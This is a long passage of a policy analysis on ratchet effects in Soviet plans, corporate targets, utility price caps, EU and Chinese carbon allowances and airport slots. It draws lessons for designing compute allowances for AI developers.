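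What the other regulator knows also matters. In the concession-stand game, the second firm hadn't seen the worker's output. If both firms had known that the worker was able, the payoffs would have allowed them to settle on the high rent together. Governments that shared audit results under a treaty would also have the same information, so sharing results to enforce the cap could bring back the incentive to conceal.

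Where competition did work, the firms learned which workers were able but mostly couldn't use the information. Each firm also earned about half as much as without competition, but mainly because there were two firms for every worker. A regulator competing with a country that had no cap would have the same difficulty using what it learned. Developers might disclose their efficiency freely, but only because the regulator no longer dared to tighten anyone's terms. The information may still be worth having, because the regulator could use it for safety purposes.

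A treaty that fixed each country's total would avoid some of this damage, since each government would have a limited pool of allowances to offer developers. But few countries have enough compute to make a serious offer, and a leading American developer seems very unlikely to move to China for a better allowance.

A single regulator could more easily copy the version with two workers per firm. It could let rivals compete for a developer's allowance, so that a developer claiming to need 100 units for work that others do with 60 might lose its compute to them. Developers would then want to look efficient. But able workers earned least in that version, so the strongest developers would presumably resist the scheme. It would also keep moving compute to whoever could do the most with it, which would be a poor fit for a regulator trying to slow AI development.

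### How far the results apply to AI developers

Most of the differences between these subjects and AI companies suggest that the companies would respond more strongly. Students hid their ability for 16 cents a round, and larger stakes made people strategic sooner. In the concession-stand game, the future counted for twice as much as the present, but for a company that discounts at 10% a year, all later years together count for ten times as much as the current one. The students learned mostly in the first ten rounds, equivalent to ten years of annual revisions, but a company with expert staff could do the calculation before the first revision.

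A regulator may, however, be harder to fool than the firms in the experiment, because hiding ability works only if the person setting the terms thinks it is fairly rare. Charness and colleagues made only a third of the workers able for this reason. If more than 45% had been able, firms would have done better to charge everyone the high rent and lose the less able workers. A regulator that knows training methods improve every year might suspect that most developers need less compute than they claim, and tighten everyone's terms. A developer would then gain little by hiding its own improvements, unless the regulator held back for fear of crippling a less efficient developer.

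The other difference is that the experiments mostly studied individuals. Someone stuffing envelopes can slow down without telling anyone, but a company that hides a training method needs everyone who worked on it to keep quiet, including those who later join a rival or talk to the regulator. The experiments may therefore overstate how well a company could conceal its efficiency. Burning compute doesn't require so many people to keep quiet, because the company can log the extra jobs as ordinary research and perhaps only a few managers need to know their real purpose.

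## Records from state plans, bonuses and price regulation

Most of the experiments lasted minutes or days and paid small sums. Soviet managers, business-unit heads and regulated utilities faced a similar choice for years, with careers and large amounts of money at stake. But their records usually lack a comparison group, so something other than the ratchet effect may explain what they did.

### Soviet factories

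The American economist Joseph Berliner studied Soviet management when Western researchers had little access to Soviet factories. His *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) drew on interviews with emigrants who had worked in Soviet industry in the 1930s and 1940s. The managers he described hoarded plant capacity, labour and materials. They rushed to meet quotas at the end of each plan period, a habit known as "storming", and favoured products that were easy to make over those customers wanted. They also relied on agents who used personal connections to find scarce supplies.

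Soviet planners commonly set targets by adding a few per cent to last year's output, a method known as planning "from the achieved level". Suppose a factory with a target of 100 units could make 110, its capacity grows by 5% a year, and the planner adds 5% to whatever it produces. If the manager makes 110, next year's target is 115.5, the factory's full capacity. If the manager makes 100, the target is 105, which leaves a margin of 10.5 units. Soviet bonuses depended mainly on reaching the target and paid much less for going beyond it, so making all 110 units would earn the manager little extra now and put the whole bonus at risk every year afterwards. The incentive to hold back is weaker in Weitzman's model because each extra unit earns the same bonus.

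Much of this behaviour would make sense even if targets never rose. Deliveries were unreliable, so a manager with a permanently fixed target would still have wanted spare stocks and capacity, and a deadline alone is enough to cause storming. People who had left the country may also have remembered the system at its worst.

Historians could check the emigrants' accounts once the Soviet archives opened. *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of this research by Gregory and Harrison (2005), describes rich new evidence on the information and incentives that guided managers under Stalin. Markevich and Gregory (2003) used official documents to trace how the leadership, the ministries and the enterprises made annual and quarterly plans for industrial supplies in the 1930s. The published version, *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich 2005), concludes that the documents confirm the general picture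 in the Western literature. This makes it less likely that the emigrants misled Berliner, but doesn't separate managers' fear of higher targets from their fear of shortages.

The planners' formula was also much less stable than Weitzman's. Superiors changed plans while they were in force, and often lowered a target late in the year for an enterprise that was about to miss it. A manager could therefore get an easy target either by producing less this year or by pleading hardship before the year ended. Pleading hardship works only if the regulator has discretion, and AI developers would try it.

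Managers could also manipulate the unit of measurement. Planners measured the output of different goods in rubles at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27", so that a ministry could add up tractors and lathes. New products had no price from those years, and *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (Harrison, 1998) shows that producers inflated their plan prices. The government abolished the system in 1950 but soon brought it back with a new base year.

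A compute regulator would face the same problem when converting new chips into H100-equivalents. A developer would want a low conversion rate when auditors compare its compute use with its allowance, and a high one when they calculate its baseline. The regulator could limit the problem by fixing one rate for both purposes before the chip came into use.

### Promises of stable norms

Soviet leaders understood the ratchet effect and repeatedly tried to promise enterprises more stable terms. They usually did this by setting a norm, such as a fixed share of profit that an enterprise could put into its bonus fund every year. Kushnirsky (1982), who had worked in a Soviet planning institute, lists the use of norms to allocate resources among the institute's main research subjects.

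The best-known attempt was the reform led by the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin. *On Improving Industrial Management* (1965) set out the changes, which judged enterprises less by gross output and more by profitability, sales and quality, and gave managers more say over investment, wages and bonuses. The norms for bonus funds were supposed to last for several years, but ministries kept revising them.

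Planners made a more specific promise in an experiment at the Shchekino chemical plant. An ordinary factory that cut its workforce lost the corresponding wage money, so it had a reason to keep workers it didn't need. Planners let Shchekino keep its wage fund at the 1967 level from 1968 to 1970, whatever happened to the number of workers. The plant could use the money it saved, and it did reduce staff. But it combined jobs and mechanised production at the same time, so the promise may not explain the whole reduction. A job cut at the start of 1968 would free money for three years, but one cut at the start of 1970 would free it for only one, so managers had a reason to delay late savings until they knew the next terms.

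Later promises did not last either. Hewett (1984) calls the reform decree of July 1979 "virtually stillborn". He writes that new reforms arrived every five or six years, around the time of the next five-year plan, and cites Berliner, who called this the "routinization" of change.

Nobody seems to have counted how many individual norms ministries broke, but the reform cycle gives a rough rate. If new rules replace the old ones every five or six years, the chance of a reset in any year is about 18%. At those odds and an interest rate of 10%, the formula for an unreliable promise, p × h/(r+h), implies that a compute developer would value the future allowance from one more unit of use at 0.64p. That is nearly as much as under a rule that openly updates by a quarter every year (0.71p). The true figure for Soviet enterprises was probably worse, because ministries also revised terms between reforms.

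During perestroika, the reforms of the late 1980s, planners lengthened the plan period to five years to remove the ratchet effect. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, this did not work. Enterprises had no wholesale market to buy from and still depended on their suppliers to fulfil their plans. Bonuses were still tied mainly to the annual output target, which planners could revise each year.

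A five-year compute schedule would have the same weakness if the government used developers' latest results in annual reviews of something else they needed, such as data-centre permits or public contracts. A developer would then have to protect its standing in those reviews, even if its allowance was safe.

Ministries also had practical reasons to break their promises. They had to meet their own annual plans, so when one enterprise fell short, the easiest source of help was another that had done well. Changes in official prices could also make an old norm far too generous or far too strict. A compute regulator with a fixed industry total would face the same pressure to redistribute whenever one developer had spare units and another claimed to be in trouble.

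Managers who missed a target sometimes reported output that didn't exist, and a Soviet statistical official said in 1989 that prosecutions for this were rare. Those that did happen concentrated on individual enterprises, and enforcement was weaker against more important offenders. A compute regulator might find it similarly hard to act against a developer that accounts for a third of the national industry.

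### Finding a ratchet in company data

Company records contain both targets and results, so researchers can estimate how far one affects the other. The usual method is a regression, which finds the line that best relates next year's change in target to this year's deviation from target:

T(next) − T = a + λ₊ × (amount above target) + λ₋ × (amount below target)

T is this year's target, a is the usual annual increase, and a shortfall is recorded as a negative number. The slopes λ₊ and λ₋ are estimates of the update weight after years when the target was beaten and missed, respectively. If a division beats its target by $10 million and the next target rises by $8 million more than usual, λ₊ is 0.8.

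Researchers estimate separate slopes for beating and missing a target because companies may raise targets more readily than they lower them. Leone and Rock (2002) found this asymmetry in a study of budgets. LSE Accounting's *Target ratcheting* (2015) describes an extreme version, in which targets rise after a manager beats them but do not fall after a miss.

Under such a rule, a single lucky year can hurt a division for a long time. Suppose a division's results alternate between 110 and 90, its first target is 100, λ₊ is 0.6 and λ₋ is 0. A good year raises the target to 106, the following bad year leaves it there, and the next good year raises it to 108.4. The target approaches 110, the division's best result, although the division averages only 100. A manager who foresees this has more reason to hide part of a good year's results than one whose target can also fall. The equivalent for compute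 would be a rule that cuts a developer's allowance after a year of low use but doesn't restore it after a year of high use.

The estimated slopes vary widely, even among supervisors at a single company, the Chilean drinks producer described earlier. A regulator that left allowances to case-by-case judgement could expect similar variation.

Part of even a precisely estimated slope can be an artefact. Suppose head office ignores results when it sets targets, and by chance sets some too high and others too low. A division is likely to beat an unusually low target, and next year's target will probably be higher simply because this year's was so low. If targets and results vary independently and by the same amount, the regression gives a slope of 0.5, although results have no influence on targets.

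Sensible forecasting also produces a slope. If 60% of an unexpected gain usually lasts, the best forecast for next year rises by 60% of the gain, and so does a target that follows the forecast. Sensible forecasting can also explain differences between λ₊ and λ₋. A gain from a new product will probably last, while a one-off loss, such as a write-down on old stock, has little bearing on next year, so head office would be right to respond more to good years than to bad ones.

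The slope describes the company's rule, while the ratchet effect is the manager's response to it. Bouwens and Kroos (2011) tested for this response directly and found that shop managers who had sold well in the first three quarters of the year reduced their sales activity in the fourth. This is closer to what the theory predicts, but managers may also relax once they are sure of this year's bonus, which would produce the same fall in sales even if next year's targets never changed.

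### Companies that hold back from full revision

*The Ratchet Effect*, published in *Management Science* in 2024, avoids some of these problems by using managers' own reports of how hard their targets are. As described earlier, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer found that managers considered their targets easier after good results. Harder targets would have given them reason to regret those results. Perceived difficulty fell more where successful managers had more private information about future performance and where the company's long-term commitments were more credible.

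That pattern fits the theory of commitment quite well. To get managers to reveal what they can do, a company has to let them keep some of the benefit, which is easier when people believe its promises. A simpler explanation is that managers with good private information already know next year will go well, so they find any reasonable target easy. Selection could also contribute, because if managers with the harshest targets leave or stop answering the survey, those who remain will report easier ones. Hard targets can change who stays in a job as well as how hard people work, and *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets* (Artz, Böke and colleagues, 2025) examines both effects.

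The evidence on bonuses also suggests that companies only partly revise targets in response to past performance. LSE Accounting reports a study of how far 666 entities use past performance to set earnings targets in their annual bonus plans. According to the LSE blog, managers who have been meeting or beating their targets get comparatively easy ones. The advantage doesn't last, because businesses change, and managers typically get no bonus for falling short and can miss only a few times. Good performers therefore keep a temporary share of what they achieve, much as a utility does under a rolling carry-over.

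Some companies rely on reputation. Bhaskar mentions Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer of welding equipment that became known for never using what it learned to cut its piece rates. Its workers could see from experience that working faster wouldn't lower their rate. A new compute regulator would have no such record, and would have to ask developers to trust it during the years when they were deciding how much to reveal.

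Some companies set targets by comparing employees with one another. IESE Insight's *The Tao of target setting* describes research by Aranda, Arellano and Dávila on a large company with hundreds of branches, which found that target setting works best when it accounts for the performance of others in similar roles. Such comparisons would be much harder for a regulator with four developers than for a company with many similar branches.

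In *How do targets shape trust and motivation*, the accounting researcher Jasmijn Bol also reports that supervisors give easier targets to high-status subordinates, who are more likely to challenge decisions they dislike. Incomplete revision of targets can therefore come from a wish to avoid arguments as well as from a deliberate policy of rewarding good performance. In a compute scheme, the largest developers could get lenient terms for the same reason, regardless of the written updating rule.

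### Price caps in Chile

The utility price caps described earlier offer a cleaner test because everyone knows the dates of the reviews. Regulators reset these caps every few years based on the company's costs. After privatising British Gas in 1986, Britain limited its price rises to inflation minus a set percentage, known as X.

A company can postpone genuine savings until after a reset, and it can also spend more during the review to make its costs look high. Both tactics make costs fall early in the period and rise near its end.

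Chile began its electricity reform in 1982, and Pollitt (2004), in *Electricity Reform in Chile*, calls it the first comprehensive reform in the world in recent times. Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, found that the reported costs of Chile's electricity distributors had fallen as a share of revenue since price caps began. From 1989, however, costs fell sharply early in each four-year period and rose again at the time of the regulatory review.

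Rising costs during a review don't necessarily mean that a company is padding them. Maintenance may follow a similar cycle, or costs may be catching up after cuts that went too far. The ratio of costs to revenue also rises when revenue falls, even if the company's spending stays the same.

Di Tella and Dyck therefore looked at share prices. They built a "naive" forecast of each company's costs that ignored the timing of reviews, and compared it with the costs the company reported each quarter. When costs exceeded the forecast, the company's shares generally did worse than expected, but during review periods higher costs raised the share price. Wasteful spending or bad luck should hurt a company's shares at any time, so the reversal suggests that investors expected the regulator to turn higher reported costs into higher prices.

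This is good evidence that companies gained from reporting high costs during reviews, but weaker evidence that they inflated those costs on purpose. A company whose costs had really risen would also gain from reporting the rise just before the regulator set new prices. The share-price effects shrank over time, which may have been because investors learned to expect inflated costs or because the regulator became harder to fool.

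Chile's formulas set prices for a hypothetical efficient firm, according to Bustos and Galetovic in *Monopoly Regulation, Chilean Style*. In principle, a real company's waste doesn't affect these prices, so padding should have been less useful there than elsewhere. But the regulator still has to find out what an efficient firm would spend, and the real companies are the obvious source. A compute regulator that based allowances on what "an efficient developer" would need would depend on its developers for information in the same way.

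### Spending more in the base year

Germany provides a comparison group. Since 2009 its regulator has capped the revenue of electricity network operators for five years at a time. Each cap starts from the operator's actual costs, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *The main tools of incentive regulation in Germany*. The regulator examines these costs two years before a period begins, using the accounts for the last full financial year, so 2011 was the base year for the period that began in 2014.

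Suppose an operator spent an extra €1 in 2011, and the regulator accepted it and raised the cap by €1 in each year from 2014 to 2018. At an interest rate of 10%, the added revenue would be worth about €3.10 in 2011. The operator therefore gains by spending more than it needs. This resembles the use-it-or-lose-it problem under a compute allowance, except that operators can spend more on almost anything.

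Cullmann and Nieswand (2016), in *Regulation and Investment Incentives in Electricity Distribution*, studied 109 German distributors and found that investment rose after 2009, especially in the base year. The timing fits the theory, but Germany was also adding solar power at record speed around 2011, and networks had to expand to connect it.

*Incentive regulation* (Hellwig, Schober and Cabral, 2019) examines how costs changed between the base year and other years for two groups of operators under different legal rules. The regulator compares most larger operators with one another and gives each its own efficiency score. Operators with fewer than 30,000 customers can skip this comparison and receive the same preset score as the rest of their group. If all operators faced the same economic conditions, a larger rise in costs among the small operators should reflect the difference in rules.

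Operators under the simpler scheme incurred more costs in the base year. The difference was about 10% of total cost among the most efficient quarter of firms. The 2018 version by Hellwig and colleagues put it at about 7%, so the size depends on the estimation method. The journal version, *Low-Powered vs High-Powered Incentives* (2020), again found the extra costs among the relatively efficient operators, as the theory predicts when efficient firms imitate inefficient ones.

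Earlier results from the same project, based on 111 operators between 2010 and 2013, suggest another motive. Under a preset score, all operators must make similar savings, including those with little left to save. An efficient operator could protect itself by adding costs in the base year that it could remove later. Efficient operators became less efficient over these years, while small operators that benefited from the preset score improved. The uniform requirement may therefore have caused some of the waste, and a rule that tightened every developer's compute allowance by the same percentage could likewise lead the most efficient developer to waste compute.

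The research controlled for solar power, but those years contain only one base year, so any other event that affected small, efficient networks differently in 2011 could produce the same result. The same pattern in a second base year would make the case much stronger.

Operators can also raise their costs by supplying more. *Monopoly regulation through cost-based revenue caps employing a base year approach* shows in theory that a German-style cap can lead a monopoly to supply too much in the base year to profit in the other years. Adding a suitable limit on prices improves the outcome. This oversupply is the closest of the utility results to a developer running extra experiments in a reference year.

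Casarin (2014), in *Productivity throughout regulatory cycles in gas utilities*, found less strategic cost cutting when reviews were frequent, and a smaller ratchet problem when the company didn't choose its own investment. Where neither condition held, productivity followed the pattern expected if companies timed their cost cutting strategically.

Short cap periods give a company less reason to delay a saving until the next review, because they reduce what it gains from making the saving in any year. At 10% interest, a company under a two-year cap keeps only 17% of the value of a permanent saving made in the first year, less than half of what it would keep under a five-year cap.

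## Records from emissions trading

Carbon markets resemble compute allowances more than utility price caps do, because governments often base a firm's free allowances on its past activity. The European Union also publishes each plant's emissions, so researchers can look for distortions at individual plants.

### How the European Union sets free allowances

The EU gives free allowances to industries that might otherwise move production abroad, a problem known as carbon leakage. The regulator starts with a plant's historical activity level, which for most products is its yearly output in a set of past reference years. It multiplies this by a product benchmark based on emissions per tonne at the most efficient 10% of plants. An industry's level of free allocation also depends on its exposure to carbon leakage (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). If the total is too large, a uniform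 correction factor reduces every plant's allocation.

In 2013, for example, the benchmark for clinker, the intermediate product used to make cement, was 0.766 allowances per tonne, and the correction factor was 0.9427. A plant with a historical activity level of one million tonnes therefore received about 722,000 allowances. Because the formula uses output, not emissions, a plant that finds a cleaner way to make the same clinker keeps all its allowances.

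For 2013 to 2020, the historical activity level was the higher of a plant's median outputs for 2005–2008 and 2009–2010. The reference years were 2014 to 2018 for allowances in 2021–2025, and 2019 to 2023, which include the pandemic and the energy crisis, for those in 2026–2030. The European Commission drafted a change from the mean to the median, which would leave out the worst years. Sandbag, a campaign group, objected in *Update of the EU ETS free allocation rules* (2023) that this would keep allocations too high. Britain, which runs its own scheme, lets operators leave 2020, or both 2020 and 2021, out of their baselines for 2027–2030, according to the UK ETS Authority's *UK ETS free allocation review*.

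A median protects a plant from one terrible year, but it can be easier to manipulate than a mean. Suppose a plant made 70, 75, 90 and 95 units in four reference years and expects to sell 80 in the fifth. Under a mean, each extra unit in the fifth year raises the baseline by a fifth of a unit. Under a median, the baseline equals the fifth year's output as long as that output is between 75 and 90, so each extra unit raises it by a whole unit. The baseline then applies for five years. Sandbag wrote in December 2023, too late for plants to exploit the change in that round, but a regulator that announced a median earlier would give some firms a strong reason to inflate output in the final year.

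The EU also adjusts allowances during each period. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1842* (2019), the authorities compare each plant's average output over the previous two years with its historical level every year. If the difference is more than 15%, the allocation rises or falls by the exact percentage. A plant with a historical level of 100 that makes 90 and then 70 receives 80% of its original allocation. After that, the allocation changes again only when the average leaves its current five-point band (20–25% below, for example). A plant that comes back within 15% gets its original allocation back.

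*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/772* amended these rules for allocations from 2026. It kept the 15% margin and the two-year average but raised the smallest adjustment that authorities make from 100 allowances to 300. Plants now stop earning free allowances on the day they close instead of the following year.

Outside the 15% margin, the rule updates fully. One more unit of output adds half a unit to the allocation in each of the next two years, which is worth 0.87p at 10% interest, nearly as much as under a baseline equal to last year's output. This ignores the five-point bands, which make the reward increase in steps. Inside the margin, extra output earns nothing until the next set of reference years.

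### Measuring activity by fuel burned

For some processes the EU has no product benchmark, so it measures activity by the heat or fuel a plant uses, much as a regulator might measure a developer's activity by its compute. A simple updating rule would then penalise a plant for saving heat and reward it for wasting heat.

The 2019 regulation dealt with changes in heat use case by case. An operator whose heat use had fallen could keep its allowances by showing that the cause was better efficiency, and the authorities could refuse an increase if the operator couldn't show that production had risen. The 2025 amendment replaced this with a formula that multiplies the plant's current output by the heat it used per unit of output in the reference years. If a plant used 1,000 units of heat to make 100 tonnes of a product in those years, and now makes the same 100 tonnes with 700 units or with 1,300,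 the formula still gives 1,000, so its allocation doesn't change. The plant can save heat without losing allowances, at least until new reference years reset the figure.

This is probably the most useful idea in the EU rules for anyone designing a compute allowance, but it depends on counting tonnes of output. A regulator could perhaps count the customers a developer serves, but research and training, the uses a pacing rule would mainly aim to limit, have no natural unit of output.

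### Cement plants that made too much clinker

The best measurement of gaming comes from an earlier, cruder version of the adjustment rule. From 2013, a plant lost half its free allowances if its output the previous year was below 50% of its historical level, three quarters if it was below 25%, and all of them if it was below 10%. By then, cement demand had fallen by half or more in several countries, so many plants were near one of these thresholds.

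*EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a plant with a historical level of one million tonnes of clinker that would normally make 400,000. Making another 100,000 tonnes lifts it to the 50% threshold and doubles its allocation. The extra allowances are worth €2.9 million at the carbon price of the time, about €8 a tonne, and the extra emissions cost €0.64 million. The plant therefore gains if it can get rid of the unwanted clinker for less than about €2.3 million.

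To find out how many plants did this, they studied the output of 246 clinker plants in 2012, the first year whose output counted under the rule. Plants don't publish their output, but emissions follow clinker production so closely that they could work it out from public emissions figures. Estimating what each plant would have made without the rule was harder. For this they used earlier output data and took into account national cement consumption, economic growth and each plant's features, such as its size and whether it was on the coast. They then ran 10,000 simulations to see how uncertain the result was.

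The rule led plants to make an estimated 6.4 million extra tonnes of clinker, about 5% of EU output, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 10.2 million. This added 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Nearly all of the effect was in countries where demand had collapsed. Production there was 15% higher than it would have been without the rule, and in Greece it was 56% higher. In those countries the thresholds should have cut the allocation of 50 plants, but only 20 lost allowances.

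The table gives the free allowances that cement plants would have received for 2012 activity under each rule, in millions.

| Rule | Countries with low demand | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed allocation, no thresholds | 74.5 | 144.5 |
| Thresholds, if plants had not responded | 55.1 | 123.2 |
| Thresholds, as plants did respond | 68.4 | 138.1 |
| Allocation proportional to output | 36.1 | 98.2 |

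The thresholds were meant to take back allowances that plants no longer needed, but gaming undid about 70% of the saving. The companies' reward was fairly small. In the low-demand countries, gaming raised their potential gain from surplus allowances by about €55 million. That was less than €8 for each extra tonne of clinker, while moving a tonne 100 km by road cost about €8.60.

The finding is more convincing because there is evidence of where the extra clinker went. Net clinker exports from the low-demand countries rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012, mainly to Africa and Latin America. Spanish producers put more clinker into their cement, raising its share from 76% to 82% and reversing earlier progress towards cleaner cement. Some companies moved production between their own plants. One Portuguese plant raised its output from about 34% to 64% of its historical level,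 while the company's other two plants produced less. Executives interviewed for an earlier study also consistently confirmed that they adjusted output in this way.

The estimate depends on a guess about what plants would have done without the rule, and it covers one year in a deep slump. Branger and colleagues also assume that the rule had no effect on cement prices or consumption, and that nobody stockpiled clinker. The extra emissions may not have raised the EU's total in the long run, because cement companies were using up allowances under a fixed cap.

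### Gaming near the 15% margin

Gaming concentrates around a threshold because a small change in output there can bring a large reward. For example, a plant under the present EU rule might have a historical level of 100, receive one free allowance per unit of that level, and need one allowance for each unit it makes. If its market shrinks for good and it makes 85 units every year, it stays within the rule's margin and still receives all 100 free allowances.

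| Units the plant can sell each year | Extra units needed to reach 85 | Extra free allowances each year | Allowances left over per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1 | 16 | 15 |
| 80 | 5 | 20 | 3 |
| 70 | 15 | 30 | 1 |
| 60 | 25 | 40 | 0.6 |

The plant is always 15 allowances better off after covering its extra emissions, but the further it is from the threshold, the more unwanted output it has to produce to get them. A plant that can sell 84 units will almost certainly make one more, while a plant that can sell 60 will make up the difference only if disposing of the surplus costs very little. The same thing happens at the top of the margin, where a plant that sells 112 units could make 116 and receive 116 allowances instead of 100.

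The reward is smaller than under the old rule, which let a plant at 40% gain 50 allowances by making ten more units. But output falls by 15% much more often than by 50%, so more plants will be close enough to the threshold to try it. Averaging over two years also gives a plant time to react. If it makes only 76 units in one year, it can make 94 the next and keep its full allocation.

No study appears to have tested whether plants cluster just inside the 15% margin. The nearest evidence is *Cutting Free Allocation Cuts Emissions* (Willemaers, 2025), a working paper on the period since 2021, when the EU cut free allowances by different amounts for different plants. Plants had followed similar trends before the change, but a plant that lost ten percentage points more of its allocation emitted about 3.5% less afterwards. This fits the view that output-linked allowances subsidize production, so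 cutting them lowers emissions, but it doesn't show that plants were making things nobody wanted.

For compute, a margin would reduce waste. The developer with 100 units that needs 80 this year and 110 next year would burn all 20 spare units if its next allowance equalled its latest use. With a 15% margin, it would burn only five, spending $5 million to protect 20 units worth about $55 million today. A developer that needed 90 would burn none. The regulator could therefore expect less waste overall, but it would be concentrated among developers that need just under 85% of their allowance, which would make it easier for auditors to target.

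### What updating is supposed to achieve

Governments update allowances to stop firms from profiting from those they no longer need and to keep production from moving abroad. These claimed benefits are harder to measure than the distortions. According to the cement figures, the thresholds took back 6.4 million allowances and caused 6.4 million tonnes of unneeded clinker production.

Branger and colleagues prefer allocation in proportion to output, without thresholds, which they calculate would have saved another 40 million allowances. But they assume that plants would produce the same amount under either system. Economists usually expect output-based allowances to raise domestic production and reduce imports, because every tonne produced earns allowances. The evidence they cite on leakage also comes from models. A study of American cement, for instance, found that taking allowances away from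 closed plants would reduce leakage for a while but keep old, inefficient plants running too long.

The interviews with cement executives also showed that companies avoided passing the cost of carbon on to customers, partly because they feared losing future free allowances if they raised prices without losing business to foreign rivals. Governments gave them allowances on the grounds that they couldn't raise prices, so a successful price rise would have weakened their case. AI developers that received generous allowances because they claimed to be losing ground to foreign competitors would have a similar reason to conceal how well they were doing.

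### China and the American sulphur market

China's national carbon market goes further in linking allowances to output. Launched in 2021, it is the largest in the world by emissions covered, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. The government sets a benchmark for emissions per unit of output and lowers it over time. Yicai Global's *China’s Carbon Market to Fully Price Emissions by 2030* reports that the market has had no cap on total emissions.

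Suppose the benchmark is 0.8 allowances per megawatt-hour. A power station that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour has to obtain only 0.1 of an allowance for each extra megawatt-hour, and one that emits 0.7 tonnes gains 0.1. Because allowances depend on current rather than past output, neither station has a reason to keep output high to protect its future allocation. This removes the ratchet effect, but also most of the pressure to produce less. S&P Global (2025) reports that some observers have called the system a "paper tiger" for this reason, and notes that under an absolute cap companies could also comply by cutting production.

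China's benchmark works, to the extent that it does, because a power station can emit less per megawatt-hour. A compute regulator couldn't copy it by giving developers allowances for each unit of compute they use, because the limit would then never bind.

China plans to move to absolute caps, starting by 2027 with industries whose emissions are relatively stable and extending the system by 2030, with both free and paid allowances, according to Gas Processing News' *China's carbon market to introduce absolute emissions caps from 2027* (2025). A paper by the Asia Society Policy Institute (2023) had recommended starting with a loose cap and tightening it gradually. The announcement in August 2025 gave companies more than a year's notice, so if the government divides the caps according to recent emissions, plants will have had time to raise theirs.

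The American sulphur dioxide programme took the opposite approach. Its 1985–1987 baseline was already in the past when Congress passed the law in 1990, so no plant could raise it. Branger and colleagues describe the allocation as a lump sum that compensated owners for a change in the rules. Old and new plants faced the same cost for each extra tonne they emitted, and none could earn future allowances by running more. Researchers had no gaming of this kind to measure because the design ruled it out, not because a test of plants' behaviour found none.

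Studies of European power companies come closer to a test, because governments there set allowances in advance for each trading period. CE Delft cites research by Reguant and Ellerman, who found no systematic relationship between the free allowances that Spanish coal plants received and how much they produced. Together with Willemaers's result for manufacturing, this suggests that free allowances affect production mainly when companies receive more of them for producing more. However, the industries and years differ, and the Spanish plants' operators may have hoped that later periods would use newer data.

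In July 2026, the Commission formally proposed the delay that CE Delft studied, which would move the end of free allowances from 2034 to 2038 for industries covered by the carbon charge on imports (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026, *Out of balance*).

### Where compute differs from carbon

Branger and colleagues could find evidence of unwanted clinker in customs statistics, in the composition of Spanish cement and in the records of neighbouring plants. Auditors could count the chip-hours of a pointless training run exactly and still have no such evidence, because the file it produces looks much like the result of a useful run. But a compute regulator could avoid another problem with the EU scheme, which allocates by plant and so lets companies shift production to whichever site is short of its threshold. Setting one allowance for a whole company would prevent this, unless developers could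 pass work to each other or to a cloud provider.

Compute is also growing, while the carbon cap is shrinking. A plant's output five years ago is a reasonable guide to its output now. If a developer's compute use doubled every year, its average over the previous five years would be only about 19% of its current use. As with the lagged baselines described earlier, scaling the average up to current needs would cancel most of the intended dilution. A growing developer would also pass a 15% margin within months. Branger and colleagues think thresholds matter less in a growing industry. They also mention industry anecdotes that the rules for new entrants may have distorted behaviour more, because a new plant has reason to run at high output while the regulator is setting its baseline. For AI, the same incentive would apply to every new developer and perhaps to every large new data centre.

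The small number of AI developers is probably the hardest difference to design around. One clinker plant barely affects a benchmark based on the best 10% of plants, but with four developers the best 10% would be a single company, which would set the standard for itself and its rivals. The Commission's 2026 proposal would let benchmarks fall by between 0.3% and 2% a year in 2031–2040, so even a large improvement would lower them by at most about a fifth over the decade. A similar limit would give AI developers something like a rolling carry-over, but training methods improve so much faster than cement kilns that the allowance would soon far exceed what they needed.

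There are also too few AI developers for anyone to repeat the cement study. That study covered 246 plants and compared countries in a slump with countries that weren't, yet its estimate of extra clinker ranged from 2.3 to 10.2 million tonnes. If four AI developers each used 5% more compute than they needed, no statistical method would separate the excess from ordinary growth.

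## Records from rights that lapse if unused

The EU takes free allowances away from plants whose output has fallen. Under some other rules, holders lose a right just because they didn't use it. Airlines can lose airport slots this way, and government agencies can lose unspent money. Scientists can lose time on public supercomputers, which is probably the closest existing thing to a compute allowance.

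### Airport slots

A slot is the right to take off or land at a busy airport at a set time. European airlines normally have to use their slots at least 80% of the time over a six-month season. An airline that consistently falls short risks losing them to rivals (Fortune, 2022).

Suppose an airline has a slot on each of the 182 days in a season but enough passengers for only 130 flights. It needs 146 flights to reach the 80% threshold, so it has a reason to run 16 extra flights nearly empty. If each of those loses €15,000, the airline pays €240,000 to keep the slot for the same season next year. As with the cement plants, the incentive is strongest for airlines just short of the threshold, and an airline that has already flown 146 times gains nothing from an empty flight.

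The European Commission dropped the requirement when the pandemic began and brought it back at 50% in October 2021. It had chosen that figure in July 2021, months before the Omicron variant reduced demand again. According to Which?'s *What are ghost flights and why are they so controversial?*, the Commission planned to raise the threshold to 64% for the summer of 2022.

That winter Lufthansa's chief executive, Carsten Spohr, said the group had to operate 18,000 "extra, unnecessary flights" to keep its slots, according to City A.M.'s *Ryanair calls on EU to ignore ghost flights claims*. CNN reports that Greenpeace estimated the total for Europe by scaling up this number from Lufthansa's 17% share of European air traffic. That implies about 106,000 flights, and Greenpeace put their emissions at 2.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

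That estimate assumes that other airlines were in the same position as Lufthansa. It also treats the 18,000 flights as waste, but a Lufthansa spokesperson told DW, in *EU airlines seek relief to avoid 'ghost flights'*, that they were normal flights with weak demand, open to passengers and cargo. According to Airport Technology, a Commission official said that no airline had given the Commission evidence of empty flights. FlightGlobal's *EU says Lufthansa ‘ghost flights’ unnecessary as Ryanair wades in* reports that the Commission also denied that its rules made such flights necessary. Both airlines had a stake in the dispute, since Lufthansa was asking for more lenient rules and Ryanair, which urged the EU to ignore Lufthansa's claims, competes with it.

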